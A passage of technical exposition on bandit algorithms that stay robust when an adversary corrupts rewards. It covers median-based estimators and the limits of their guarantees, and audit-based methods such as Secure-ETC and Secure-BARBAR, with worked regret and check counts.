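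If a share ρ of an arm's observations is corrupt, their median still lies between the clean observations' quantiles at 1/2 − ρ and 1/2 + ρ. The learner can identify the best arm if its lower quantile is above the upper quantiles of all other arms. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ and smallest gap Δ, Guan and colleagues guarantee regret of order log T when

ρ < Φ(Δ/4σ) − 1/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The limit is about 10% for a gap of one standard deviation and 19% for a gap of two. At 10%, the attacker corrupts about 100,000 of a million rewards. Regret can stay logarithmic because the attacker cannot concentrate its corruption on the early rounds or on the best arm's pulls.

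Guan and colleagues simulated ten Gaussian arms whose means were two standard deviations apart, with rewards changed by up to 1,800 in either 12.5% or 30% of rounds. Only the two median algorithms had logarithmic regret, while the regret of UCB, ε-greedy, Exp3 and UCB with a plain median grew linearly. The 30% rate is above the Gaussian limit, and the learner explored far less than the theorem requires, so the method can work in conditions its guarantee doesn't cover. The median algorithms also did best when real radios had to find the clearest of five channels while a jammer interfered with some transmissions.

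The method does not suit clicks, because two advertisements with different click rates can have the same median reward. Both medians are 0 if the rates are 5% and 3%, and both are 1 if the rates are 90% and 60%. The guarantee also does not hold if the attacker can choose which rounds to corrupt, as someone who edits click records can.

### Checking rewards against a trusted source

Algorithms designed for a corruption budget lose their guarantee once the attacker exceeds it. Rangi and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner use extra resources, such as an audit or a secure connection, to see the clean reward of the arm it has just pulled. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so later corruption has no effect.

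Secure-ETC has expected regret of order log T / Δ, summed over the suboptimal arms, and the expected number of checks is of order log T / Δ². Both bounds hold against a strong adversary with an unlimited budget. Secure-ETC may occasionally keep exploring until the end of the run, so Rangi and colleagues also give Secure-UCB, a version of UCB that has guarantees of the same order without a separate exploration phase. They prove that no algorithm can keep regret at order log T with a lower order of checks.

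If Secure-ETC explores by elimination, then with means of 0.9 and 0.6 and a million rounds, it needs about 1,290 pulls of each arm, or 2,580 checks, and its regret is about 390. Checking about 0.26% of the rewards prevents a possible loss of 300,000. Smaller gaps between the means require many more checks. With click rates of 5% and 3%, the same calculation gives about 580,000 checks, more than half the rewards in the run.

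If the learner can make only B checks and the attacker's budget is unlimited, worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). With two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this is about 14,000, ignoring constants. The learner can do better if the corruption is small. Against a weak adversary, Secure-BARBAR checks about B/K pulls of each arm and keeps BARBAR's later estimates close to the averages of the checked rewards. Its regret is at most of order

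K × min(C_max, T√(K/B))

plus BARBAR's usual regret on clean rewards, up to logarithms. In the same example, the checks improve on BARBAR's corruption term only when C_max is above about 14,000. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method for a strong adversary, but the learner has to know the corruption budget in advance.
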